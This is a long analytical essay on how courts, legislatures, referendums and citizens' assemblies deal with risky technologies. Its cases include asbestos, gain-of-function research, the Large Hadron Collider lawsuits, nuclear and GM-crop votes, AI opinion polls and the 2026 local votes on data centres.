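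On 19 November 2026 the judges decided that nobody had shown a right to sue. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, faulted the industry associations for not explaining who their members were or how the rule injured them. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls this the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive a challenge in an appeals court. No judge decided whether the ban's benefits justify its costs. Other rules remain vulnerable. In September the same court threw out EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, and the agency's finding that the chemical was too risky, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*.

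Strict review protects useful products from hasty bans, and the judges in 1991 raised a reasonable objection to banning asbestos pipe. But the same procedure took 45 years to ban asbestos, a proven carcinogen, so it is unlikely to stop a technology with a small or disputed chance of catastrophe before it spreads.

### Pathogen research: did the analysis determine the decision?

Governments rarely commission a full study of the risks and benefits of a line of research before deciding whether to fund it. The United States did so for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. People disagree about doing this research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Supporters say it helps people prepare vaccines and recognise dangerous strains, while critics say safer methods could achieve the same and that one accident could harm people worldwide.

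Two influenza studies started the argument over gain-of-function research in 2011. In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some of this research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) records that officials sent 14 institutions a total of 18 letters identifying affected projects. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government, then drew up terms for an assessment and approved them unanimously in May 2015 (NSABB 2015).

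The contractor, a consulting firm called Gryphon Scientific, spent eight months on the study. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) explains that the firm measured how much riskier the modified pathogens were than the natural ones. This comparison requires less agreement about how often laboratories have accidents, because the same accident rate applies to both. But it cannot show whether the risk from research on the natural pathogens was acceptable. The firm analysed accidents numerically, deliberate misuse only partly in numbers, and benefits separately, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits to get a net result.

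Gryphon Scientific's report ran to about a thousand pages. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that outsiders had less than a month to comment on it, and he limited himself to one chapter.

NSABB also drew on a separate ethical analysis, public meetings and advice from abroad. According to its *Meeting Summary* (2016), the board concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits did not justify their risks. Its working group considered listing forbidden experiments but preferred eight principles for judging each proposal, including that the benefits should justify the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

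The study therefore helped to narrow the dispute, but later reviewers still had to make the hardest judgments. Casagrande, who led the study, told the board that its draft did not fit one of his findings on relative risk very well. His colleague warned that many researchers had stopped work only because they feared the pause might cover it.

In 2017 the White House issued guidance for case-by-case review. The health department adopted a framework based on it that December, but no other agency did. The department did not publish its reviewers' assessments or the number of proposals that researchers withdrew, so outsiders could not tell how it weighed risks against benefits. People also disagreed about which projects the rules covered. Some argued that the 2014 pause should have applied to a federally funded coronavirus study in Wuhan, but the National Institutes of Health reportedly concluded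 that it did not.

A broader policy, published in May 2024, would have combined the separate review systems on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules. Officials missed the September 2025 deadline. A former government contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

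The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July, more than ten months late. It ends federal funding for research that carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Researchers must certify whether their proposals are affected. Borderline proposals go to a new independent body, which should normally respond within 90 days and can audit up to a quarter of the proposals certified as unaffected each year. One passage of the policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, but another gives them until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

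The 2016 study influenced the 2017 rules, which took an approach similar to the board's advice, but it did not determine later decisions. In about a decade, the government moved from a pause to case-by-case review, then to broader review, and then to a ban. The 2026 policy contains no estimates of the risks or benefits. It states that in some "clear cases" the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and it keeps risk-benefit assessment for borderline proposals.

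The COVID-19 pandemic may have given officials good reason to be more cautious, whatever its origin. Some researchers doubt that any analysis could have settled the question, because data on laboratory accidents are poor and people tolerate different levels of risk. Others reply that analysts in many fields work with incomplete data. But without new estimates, nobody can check whether the ban reflects new evidence, different values or a change of government.

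The ban could also be too broad or too narrow. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said that the ban's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In an article republished by 虎嗅网, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall said that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. But the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where a funding ban has little effect.

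### Can a court stop an experiment?

Courts cannot act on a danger until somebody sues, and in American federal courts that person needs standing. As Engelhardt set out in the asbestos case, the person must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy.

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They relied on a law that requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". Gillmor (2008), in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider could create such a black hole. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009) explains that the judge found no major federal action because the United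 States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and had no say in running the machine.

The plaintiffs lost again on appeal in 2010. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges found that Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm", and that the American government was the wrong defendant because it did not control the collider. CERN, which did control it, is an international organisation with immunity from most national lawsuits. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year. It reasoned that if the size of a feared disaster were enough to stop research, anyone could stop it by predicting a large enough disaster.

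The standing test works better for ordinary dangers than for shared catastrophes. In 2006 another American appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, because two to four of its nearly 500,000 members were expected to get skin cancer as a result. Each member's risk was about 1 in 200,000. Suppose a technology had a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing all the members at once. The expected number of victims would be the same, but probably no one would die, so the group could not show that even one member was likely to be injured.

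Courts also require a dispute to be ripe, meaning that the issue is definite enough to decide and that waiting would cause real hardship. Ripeness did not decide the collider cases, but it is an obstacle for anyone suing to prevent a catastrophe. They can offer only a prediction before the experiment starts, and if they wait until the catastrophe happens, there may be no survivors to compensate.

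If a court had reached the physics, it would probably have deferred to the experts. In 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2024 it ended deference to agencies on what unclear laws mean, but not on scientific judgments. The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges should not give up so easily. He accepted that they cannot assess the physics themselves, and that almost every qualified expert has a professional interest in such experiments. Multiplying a minute probability by the loss of the whole world does not help much either, because the result depends entirely on the probability.

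Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim. They could ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether earlier work contained mistakes, and whether group loyalty or self-interest might have affected the conclusion. In the collider's case, they could examine how the safety argument had changed. Physicists first said that colliders had far too little energy to make black holes. When new theories suggested that this one might make them, CERN's reviewers relied on the prediction that the black holes would evaporate at once. Critics objected that nobody had observed such evaporation, and in 2008 physicists added evidence from dense stars, which have survived similar collisions with cosmic rays. The conclusion stayed the same as the reasons changed, which could be a sign of bias, though honest scientists also respond to criticism this way.

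Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg put the underlying problem into mathematics in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

A safety report usually gives only the chance of disaster if its reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800. Serious flaws have occurred in practice, as in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium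 would not react.

Ord and his co-authors did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. A bad argument for safety doesn't make a disaster likely, and the collider has now run for years without harm. Under their formula, a second argument is valuable. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with votes, shared assumptions reduce this benefit. A judge could ask how many independent arguments there are without fully understanding any of them.

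### Two cases that reached the evidence

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), opponents of an experiment won a delay. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria they had genetically altered to reduce frost damage. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. The National Institutes of Health had approved it, which gave the plaintiffs a federal action to challenge, unlike in the collider case. The appeals court held that officials had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread, and it blocked the experiment until they did. But it lifted a wider order that had stopped the agency from approving other releases. The law required only a proper assessment, so the judges could not forbid the experiment altogether. The field tests went ahead in 1987 without apparent harm.

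In 1998 the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers gave to animals to speed up growth, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate danger from the one Pfizer made, and the company sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The judges held that the precautionary principle lets public authorities act before a risk has fully materialised, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Authorities must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may reject their advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality, because politicians, unlike scientific committees, answer to voters.

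Judges in both cases required an assessment and left the final choice to others. *Pfizer* and the 1991 asbestos ruling are harder to reconcile. EPA lost with estimates of deaths for each product, while the EU won with incomplete evidence about a danger its advisers doubted. American law required the regulator to show that no less strict rule would be enough, whereas the European judges asked mainly whether the authorities had made an obvious mistake. Who must prove what can therefore matter more than the strength of the evidence, though a low burden of proof also makes it easier to ban something harmless.

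### Why divided legislatures keep the law they have

A legislature can do things that agencies and courts cannot, such as change the burden of proof. Any member can propose a law without waiting for a cost-benefit analysis, but getting enough people to agree to it is difficult.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose consent is needed to change the law. In the United States these are the House, the Senate and usually the president. In a parliamentary system they may be the parties in a coalition. Each accepts only proposals it prefers to the current law.

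Suppose people rate laws on a technology from 0, which means no restrictions, to 10, a complete ban. The current law is at 2. Three veto players have ideals of 4, 6 and 9, and each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal. The first will accept anything from 2 to 6, and so will the others, so the law can become stricter. If there is also a fourth veto player whose ideal is 1, it will accept only laws from 0 to 2, and no change can satisfy everyone. A fourth player at 5 would make no difference, because 5 lies between the others' ideals.

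A law generally cannot change if it lies between the laws that the two most extreme players would each prefer. The further apart those preferences are, the more laws are stuck. So elites who disagree about a technology tend to keep the existing law even when all of them dislike it.

As with unanimous votes, the error that deadlock produces depends on the starting point. It lets harmful technologies spread where they are legal by default, and can keep useful products off the market where the law requires prior approval, as it does for medicines. The model also treats the current law as fixed, but a technology can change what the same law permits in practice. A rule written for a few small laboratories may become much too weak or needlessly strict without anyone voting to change it.

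Pathogen research shows how a president can act when Congress is deadlocked. The Congressional Research Service lists bills in three successive Congresses to restrict funding for gain-of-function research, and a Senate committee approved another to create an independent review board. When the White House issued its ban in July 2026, there was still no law to extend it to privately funded work. A president can act faster by issuing an order, because nobody else has to agree. But the next president can cancel it just as easily, which helps explain why laboratories have faced so many different rules.

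Congress did reform chemicals law in 2016, and the House approved the amendment by 403 votes to 12. By then the old law suited almost nobody. Health groups wanted EPA to regain the power it had lost in 1991, while chemical companies faced a growing number of different state laws and preferred one national system. The veto players still had different goals, but the status quo had become worse for all of them, so they would accept a wider range of changes.

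Legislators also need to know what a technology is likely to do. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to tell them. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. Its staff set out policy options without recommending one, and produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Supporters credit one study, on the Social Security Administration's computers, with saving $368 million. By the end, the office cost about $22 million a year.

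The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995, despite its careful neutrality, when Congress stopped funding it. Republicans had won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government. The office had also angered President Reagan's supporters with a 1984 study casting doubt on whether his planned missile shield could work. Other critics complained that its studies often took more than a year, by which time Congress might already have voted. One explanation, based on Olson's theory of groups, is that every legislator gained a little from impartial advice but none gained enough to fight hard for it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office and could reopen it by funding it again. Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has done some of the same work.

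## Can the public decide when its leaders are divided?

When a legislature is deadlocked, a government can put the question to the voters, or to a smaller group of citizens who have time to study it. But most people know little about reactors, gene splicing or AI, so they rely partly on elite cues, which are signals from leaders or parties they trust. If the leaders disagree, a vote may just reproduce their disagreement.

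### How closely do voters follow their leaders?

The political scientist John Zaller set out the leading theory of how people form political opinions in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people who follow politics closely receive more political messages, but they are also better at spotting and rejecting messages from the side they distrust. When a pollster asks for an opinion, people answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

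According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when elites agree, people who know more about politics are more likely to support their view, but when elites disagree, the best-informed people move furthest apart. Suppose an attentive voter has an 80% chance of hearing their own party's position on a new reactor, an inattentive voter has a 20% chance, and everyone who hears the position adopts it. If one party backs the reactor and the other opposes it, and their supporters started with the same opinions, the gap in support between the two groups will be 80 percentage points among attentive voters and 20 among inattentive ones.

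Political leaders influence people's opinions, but people don't simply adopt what they hear. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt asked Americans in January 2021 about five policies, such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. For each policy, they randomly chose whether to show a person the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Seeing these positions moved people's opinions towards their own side by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, about half of that effect remained among the 773 people who completed both surveys.

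Tappin and Hewitt chose policies on which cues were already known to work, so their result is probably on the high side. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte prepared 70 real news articles with and without the parties' positions and showed them to 12,177 Americans. The effects were mostly modest, though even a modest effect can decide a close vote. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) studied 34 policies and found that the influence of cues also varies widely by issue.

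Hearing a message for years may affect opinion more than hearing it once in a survey. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that American conservatives doubt climate science largely because of what elites say. Those who followed the news were more sceptical about climate change, but following it made no difference to their views on evolution. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage and an experiment on 3,000 people, and argues that Republicans were reacting mainly against Democratic leaders who called for action. If so, a politician who campaigns against a danger can make the other party's supporters take it less seriously.

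Zaller later qualified his theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012). He wrote that the evidence of leaders' influence had never been stronger, but that people often repeat their party's line in surveys and give it little weight when they vote. Leaders also avoid positions they think voters will punish. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed no public commitment to preventing this. When the public appears to follow its leaders, the leaders may therefore sometimes have chosen their positions by anticipating how voters would react.

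All this suggests that a split along party lines is the worst starting point for a public vote on a technology. Each party's supporters take the same cue, so their votes are not the independent judgments that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) found that when parties are polarised, people give more weight to party endorsements and less to the substance of an argument, yet feel surer of their opinions. If the parties are divided internally instead, their cues are weak or contradictory, and voters have more room to respond to evidence, though they may equally respond to a local newspaper, a trade union or their feelings about the government.

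Tappin and Mckay (2026) ran two large experiments on party cues in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*. Telling people more about a policy weakened the influence of the cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This favours procedures that give voters evidence over appeals to think harder.

### Four referendums

Referendums give an authoritative answer, but it may not be an answer to the question on the ballot paper.

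| Vote | What voters decided | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Whether to start the finished Zwentendorf reactor | 50.5% against | 64% |
| Italy, 1987 | Whether to repeal three laws that helped nuclear power | 72% to 81% for repeal | 65% |
| Switzerland, 2005 | Whether to suspend the farming of genetically modified crops for five years | 55.7% for | 42% |
| Italy, 2011 | Whether to repeal the law allowing new reactors | 94% for repeal | 55% |

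Both of Austria's main parties had supported the power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. In 1977 the conservative People's Party withdrew its backing, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, didn't want his party to take sole responsibility for a project both parties had begun, so he called a referendum. Polls had pointed to a clear Yes. The official count, given in *The year 1978*, was 1,606,308 against and 1,576,839 for, so the plant would have opened if 14,735 No voters had voted Yes.

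Shortly before the vote, Kreisky told journalists that he would not rule out resigning if he lost. Bayer's history of Austria's rejection of nuclear power, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, interprets this as an attempt to rally Social Democrats. The remark also gave Kreisky's opponents a reason to vote against a reactor they might otherwise have accepted. Pelinka's *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (1983) concludes that the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition.

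Bayer gives most weight to the People's Party's decision to tell its supporters to follow their consciences. Most of those who favoured nuclear power had no party line to prompt them to vote, and many voters in the party's strongholds stayed at home. This is plausible, but the margin was so narrow that almost any influence could have tipped the result. Some voters clearly did have reactors in mind. In Vorarlberg, 84% voted No. Residents there had spent years protesting against a planned Swiss reactor just over the border, and the main newspaper opposed nuclear power. Industrial areas were more favourable than farming areas.

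Kreisky stayed in office, and six months later he won his party's best result since the war. Parliament had by then banned nuclear power unanimously, though many politicians still wanted to open the plant. Public opinion moved back in favour of it, and the Social Democrats tried to arrange a second referendum in 1985. The Chernobyl disaster ended the argument a year later. Meanwhile Austria had built a coal-fired power station near the idle reactor, so the No vote had replaced the dangers of nuclear power with those of coal.

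Italy voted on three nuclear questions in November 1987, when Chernobyl was still fresh in voters' minds. The questions concerned the government's power to choose sites over local objections, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the state electricity company's nuclear projects abroad. None was about closing the country's reactors, but politicians read the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 1990.

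The second Italian vote came three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Silvio Berlusconi's government, which wanted new reactors, suspended its plans and tried to get the vote cancelled. He said openly that voting so soon after Fukushima would rule out nuclear power for years, and that he wanted to give people time to calm down. The courts let the vote go ahead. On the same day Italians voted on water privatisation and on a law that let Berlusconi avoid court hearings, so his opponents had several reasons to turn out.

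The 94% is also misleading. An Italian referendum of this kind counts only if more than half the electorate votes, so opponents of repeal who expect to lose have a reason to boycott it. Suppose 45% of the electorate wants repeal and 30% opposes it. If everyone with an opinion votes, repeal wins, but if the opponents stay at home, turnout is only 45% and the law survives. In 2011 many supporters of nuclear power probably did stay at home, but turnout still passed the threshold. About half of all eligible voters chose repeal, which is a strong result but far from unanimous.

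The Swiss vote was more clearly about the question on the ballot. The government recommended a No, and every canton voted Yes. But no Swiss farmer was growing modified crops commercially, and many farmers backed the moratorium because they wanted to sell their produce as free of genetic modification. A voter could support it for that reason without believing the crops were dangerous.

The five-year moratorium exempted research, which gave Parliament a chance to learn before deciding. In 2012 a national research programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment, and only small economic benefits for Swiss farms. Parliament still extended the moratorium. It has now done so five times in total, most recently to the end of 2030. The wishes of consumers and farmers evidently mattered more than the evidence. They are a legitimate reason for a ban, but a temporary pause suggests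 that the decision will depend on what the research finds.

### Panels that hear the evidence first

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes between organisms. Biologists disagreed about how dangerous the work was. After crowded public hearings, the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also asked for a review board.

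The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would try to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, most of whom already had a view. Instead he picked residents from different walks of life, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who worked at a hospital. Two were doctors, but none of the members did research in the field.

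The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council, which had earlier split 5–4, voted 9–0 to make nearly all the board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous experiments, set up a permanent safety committee, and made violations punishable by closure and a fine of $200 a day.

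The board seems to have avoided both errors. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, told The Harvard Crimson that its work had impressed them. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and Feldman and Lowe argue in *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) that the strict ordinance helped to anchor the industry there. Firms knew the rules, and residents had helped to make them.

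The board answered its question well, but Sullivan had asked only about one class of experiments and their effects on public health in the city. George Church, a geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard in those years, says that the debate almost completely ignored deliberate misuse.

Denmark made such panels a regular institution. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held consensus conferences on subjects such as gene technology and food irradiation. About 15 lay people, at first recruited through newspaper advertisements, spent two weekends preparing, then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report. The reports were not binding, but Richard Sclove, an American who promoted the method, credited them with parliament's decisions to leave genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme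 and to restrict food irradiation to dried spices. Like the American Office of Technology Assessment, the board lost its government funding. The Danish government announced the decision in 2011, and the board survived as a private foundation.

In 2003 the British government sponsored a much larger exercise, "GM Nation?", a debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. People held an estimated 675 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, and 54% of those who replied never wanted the crops grown in Britain. But anyone could attend, and people with strong views were most likely to, so the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and had them meet twice, two weeks apart. As they learned more, they grew more worried about the risks, but also more willing to accept some benefits, for example in medicine and for poor countries.

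The debate did not bind the government. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of genetically modified maize, with conditions. Its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents could feel ignored, while supporters could complain that the conditions amounted to a ban.

### What do people say about AI?

Trials of the same methods on AI have mostly dealt with its everyday uses. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester, considered whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A general poll question about whether people want explainable AI would have missed this difference.

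In 2023, Meta, which develops AI, worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll, a survey that people answer before and after discussing the subject in small groups with access to experts. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A majority in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. This is useful advice for designing a product, but Meta chose the subject and didn't ask whether anyone should build much more powerful systems.

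Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss what the European Union should do about AI. They produced nine messages for EU leaders. Negotiators had already reached a political agreement on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to affect the main decision.

Ordinary surveys have asked about the pace of development more directly. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a poll of 2,000 Americans. In that poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, while 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. However, people answering such questions do not have to give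 anything up, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned delayed cures or a Chinese lead.

The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Zaller's theory predicts such a small gap when parties have not yet sent clearly opposing cues, and implies that agreement could fade if they do, as it did on climate change. Ohio's 2026 Senate race showed signs of this. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the Democrat Sherrod Brown won after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

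### The data-centre votes of November 2026

AI companies need data centres, large buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 and won one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

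Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed the industry, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding.

People's stated reasons were mostly local. Trapnell lists water, electricity and land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds electricity bills and local control. The wording of the measures fits these concerns. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and another, Grove City, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. These limits apply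 equally to data centres that store hospital records and those that train the most advanced AI.

Local votes are a poor way to slow AI down, though some voters may well have wanted to do so. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and water use, but it hardly changes the risk from AI, because the company can build elsewhere and the finished model can reach users anywhere. If a company can approach 100 towns, each with a 1 in 41 chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (40/41)^100, or about 92%. The true figure is probably higher, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised.

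If refusals became common enough, they could still make computing scarcer and slow AI everywhere. In an October poll, 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But such a slowdown would delay medical research as much as dangerous systems, and push construction towards the places that objected least. Local voters are entitled to decide what happens to their water supply, but nobody has asked them to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the benefits of AI, and the results don't show what they would say.

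### Should citizens chosen by lot decide?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for giving real power to citizens' assemblies, groups of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she says that elections favour ambitious, confident and well-connected people, so legislators tend to resemble one another. A lottery produces a group with more varied experience, which should notice more problems and find more solutions. Its members also have no campaign donors and do not have to seek re-election.

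Landemore bases part of her case on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. The experts may all get stuck at the same point, while someone who approaches the problem differently would not. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions make the result trivial and that it supports no conclusion about real groups. The practical record supports Landemore's case better than the theorem does.

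That record suggests that ordinary people can judge technical disputes if they have time and help, as the Cambridge board did. In a larger test in 2019, more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues over a long weekend, and researchers compared them with a control group. The Republicans and Democrats who took part moved much closer together on policy, which fits Tappin and Mckay's finding that information weakens party cues. But the Cambridge board assessed experiments and safety procedures that were already known. A panel on advanced AI would face experts whose estimates of catastrophe differ a hundredfold and barely changed after eight weeks of argument. More time would probably not help lay people work out which experts were right. They could still judge how much risk is worth taking for which benefits, a question on which experts have no special authority.

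Manipulation is a more serious worry. Somebody has to choose the witnesses and write the briefing papers, and if these mislead one member, they are likely to mislead most of the others. Skilled advocates have an advantage even in a fair hearing. The local news site Cambridge Day reported that the scientists who favoured the research in Cambridge had "the more polished argument", but that the data also supported them. AI companies could afford to hire very skilled advocates. Letting both camps approve the briefing material and letting members call their own witnesses would reduce the problem.

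Whoever sets the question can influence the answer without misleading anyone. Asking "How should AI be used in hospitals?" presupposes that companies will build it, while asking "Should we pause AI?" leads people to think mainly of its dangers. Landemore wants assemblies to be able to set their own agendas. This would help, but they could then neglect the decision that a government has to make.

Choosing people by lot does not quite produce a cross-section of the public either, because most of those invited decline. For its 2020 climate assembly, Britain's parliament wrote to 30,000 households, and about 6% replied. The organisers then balanced the group by age, education, region and attitude to climate change, but they could not correct for whatever makes some people willing to spend several weekends on politics.

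In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that once members of an assembly have studied a subject, they no longer think like the public they came from. She objects that everyone else is then supposed to accept the conclusions of a small group they did not choose and cannot remove, which is much like deferring to experts.

Most citizens' assemblies have had too little power to decide policy. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' climate convention "without filter". Its 150 members, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals. He immediately rejected three, and ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

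Ireland found a better way to decide on abortion, an issue its politicians had avoided for decades. An assembly of 99 citizens studied the subject and in 2017 recommended a much more liberal law, with 64% favouring abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. The referendum gave the decision an authority that the assembly lacked, which largely answers Lafont's objection. But Ireland could settle its abortion law alone, whereas a country that voted to slow AI would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere.

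## When have societies held back a valuable technology?

A country that gives up a technology cannot stop others from using it, and many people assume that somebody will always build whatever is profitable. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, went looking for exceptions. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger describes three in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies. In each, somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead but held back, mainly because of dangers or ethical objections that concerned other people. The estimates of lost value, which the group also lists in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, are only orders of magnitude:

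| Technology | Who could have gone ahead | What held them back | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries, international bodies | Scientists and campaigners who opposed experiments | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | Political decisions and costly safety rules | Billions of dollars or more and thousands of lives a year |
| Trials that infect volunteers | Drug companies | Ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 |

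### Cooling the planet

Fine particles in the stratosphere reflect a little sunlight back into space, so spraying enough of them could stop or reverse global warming. AI Impacts puts the direct cost of this form of geoengineering at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. Side effects, such as less solar power and possibly poorer harvests, might cost up to another $100 billion a year, in which case the benefits would still be ten to a hundred times the costs.

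Whoever paid would receive much less than this. A large country acting alone might see a net gain of about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with dikes. An oil company might want to save its market from climate policy, but it would gain little and risk a backlash.

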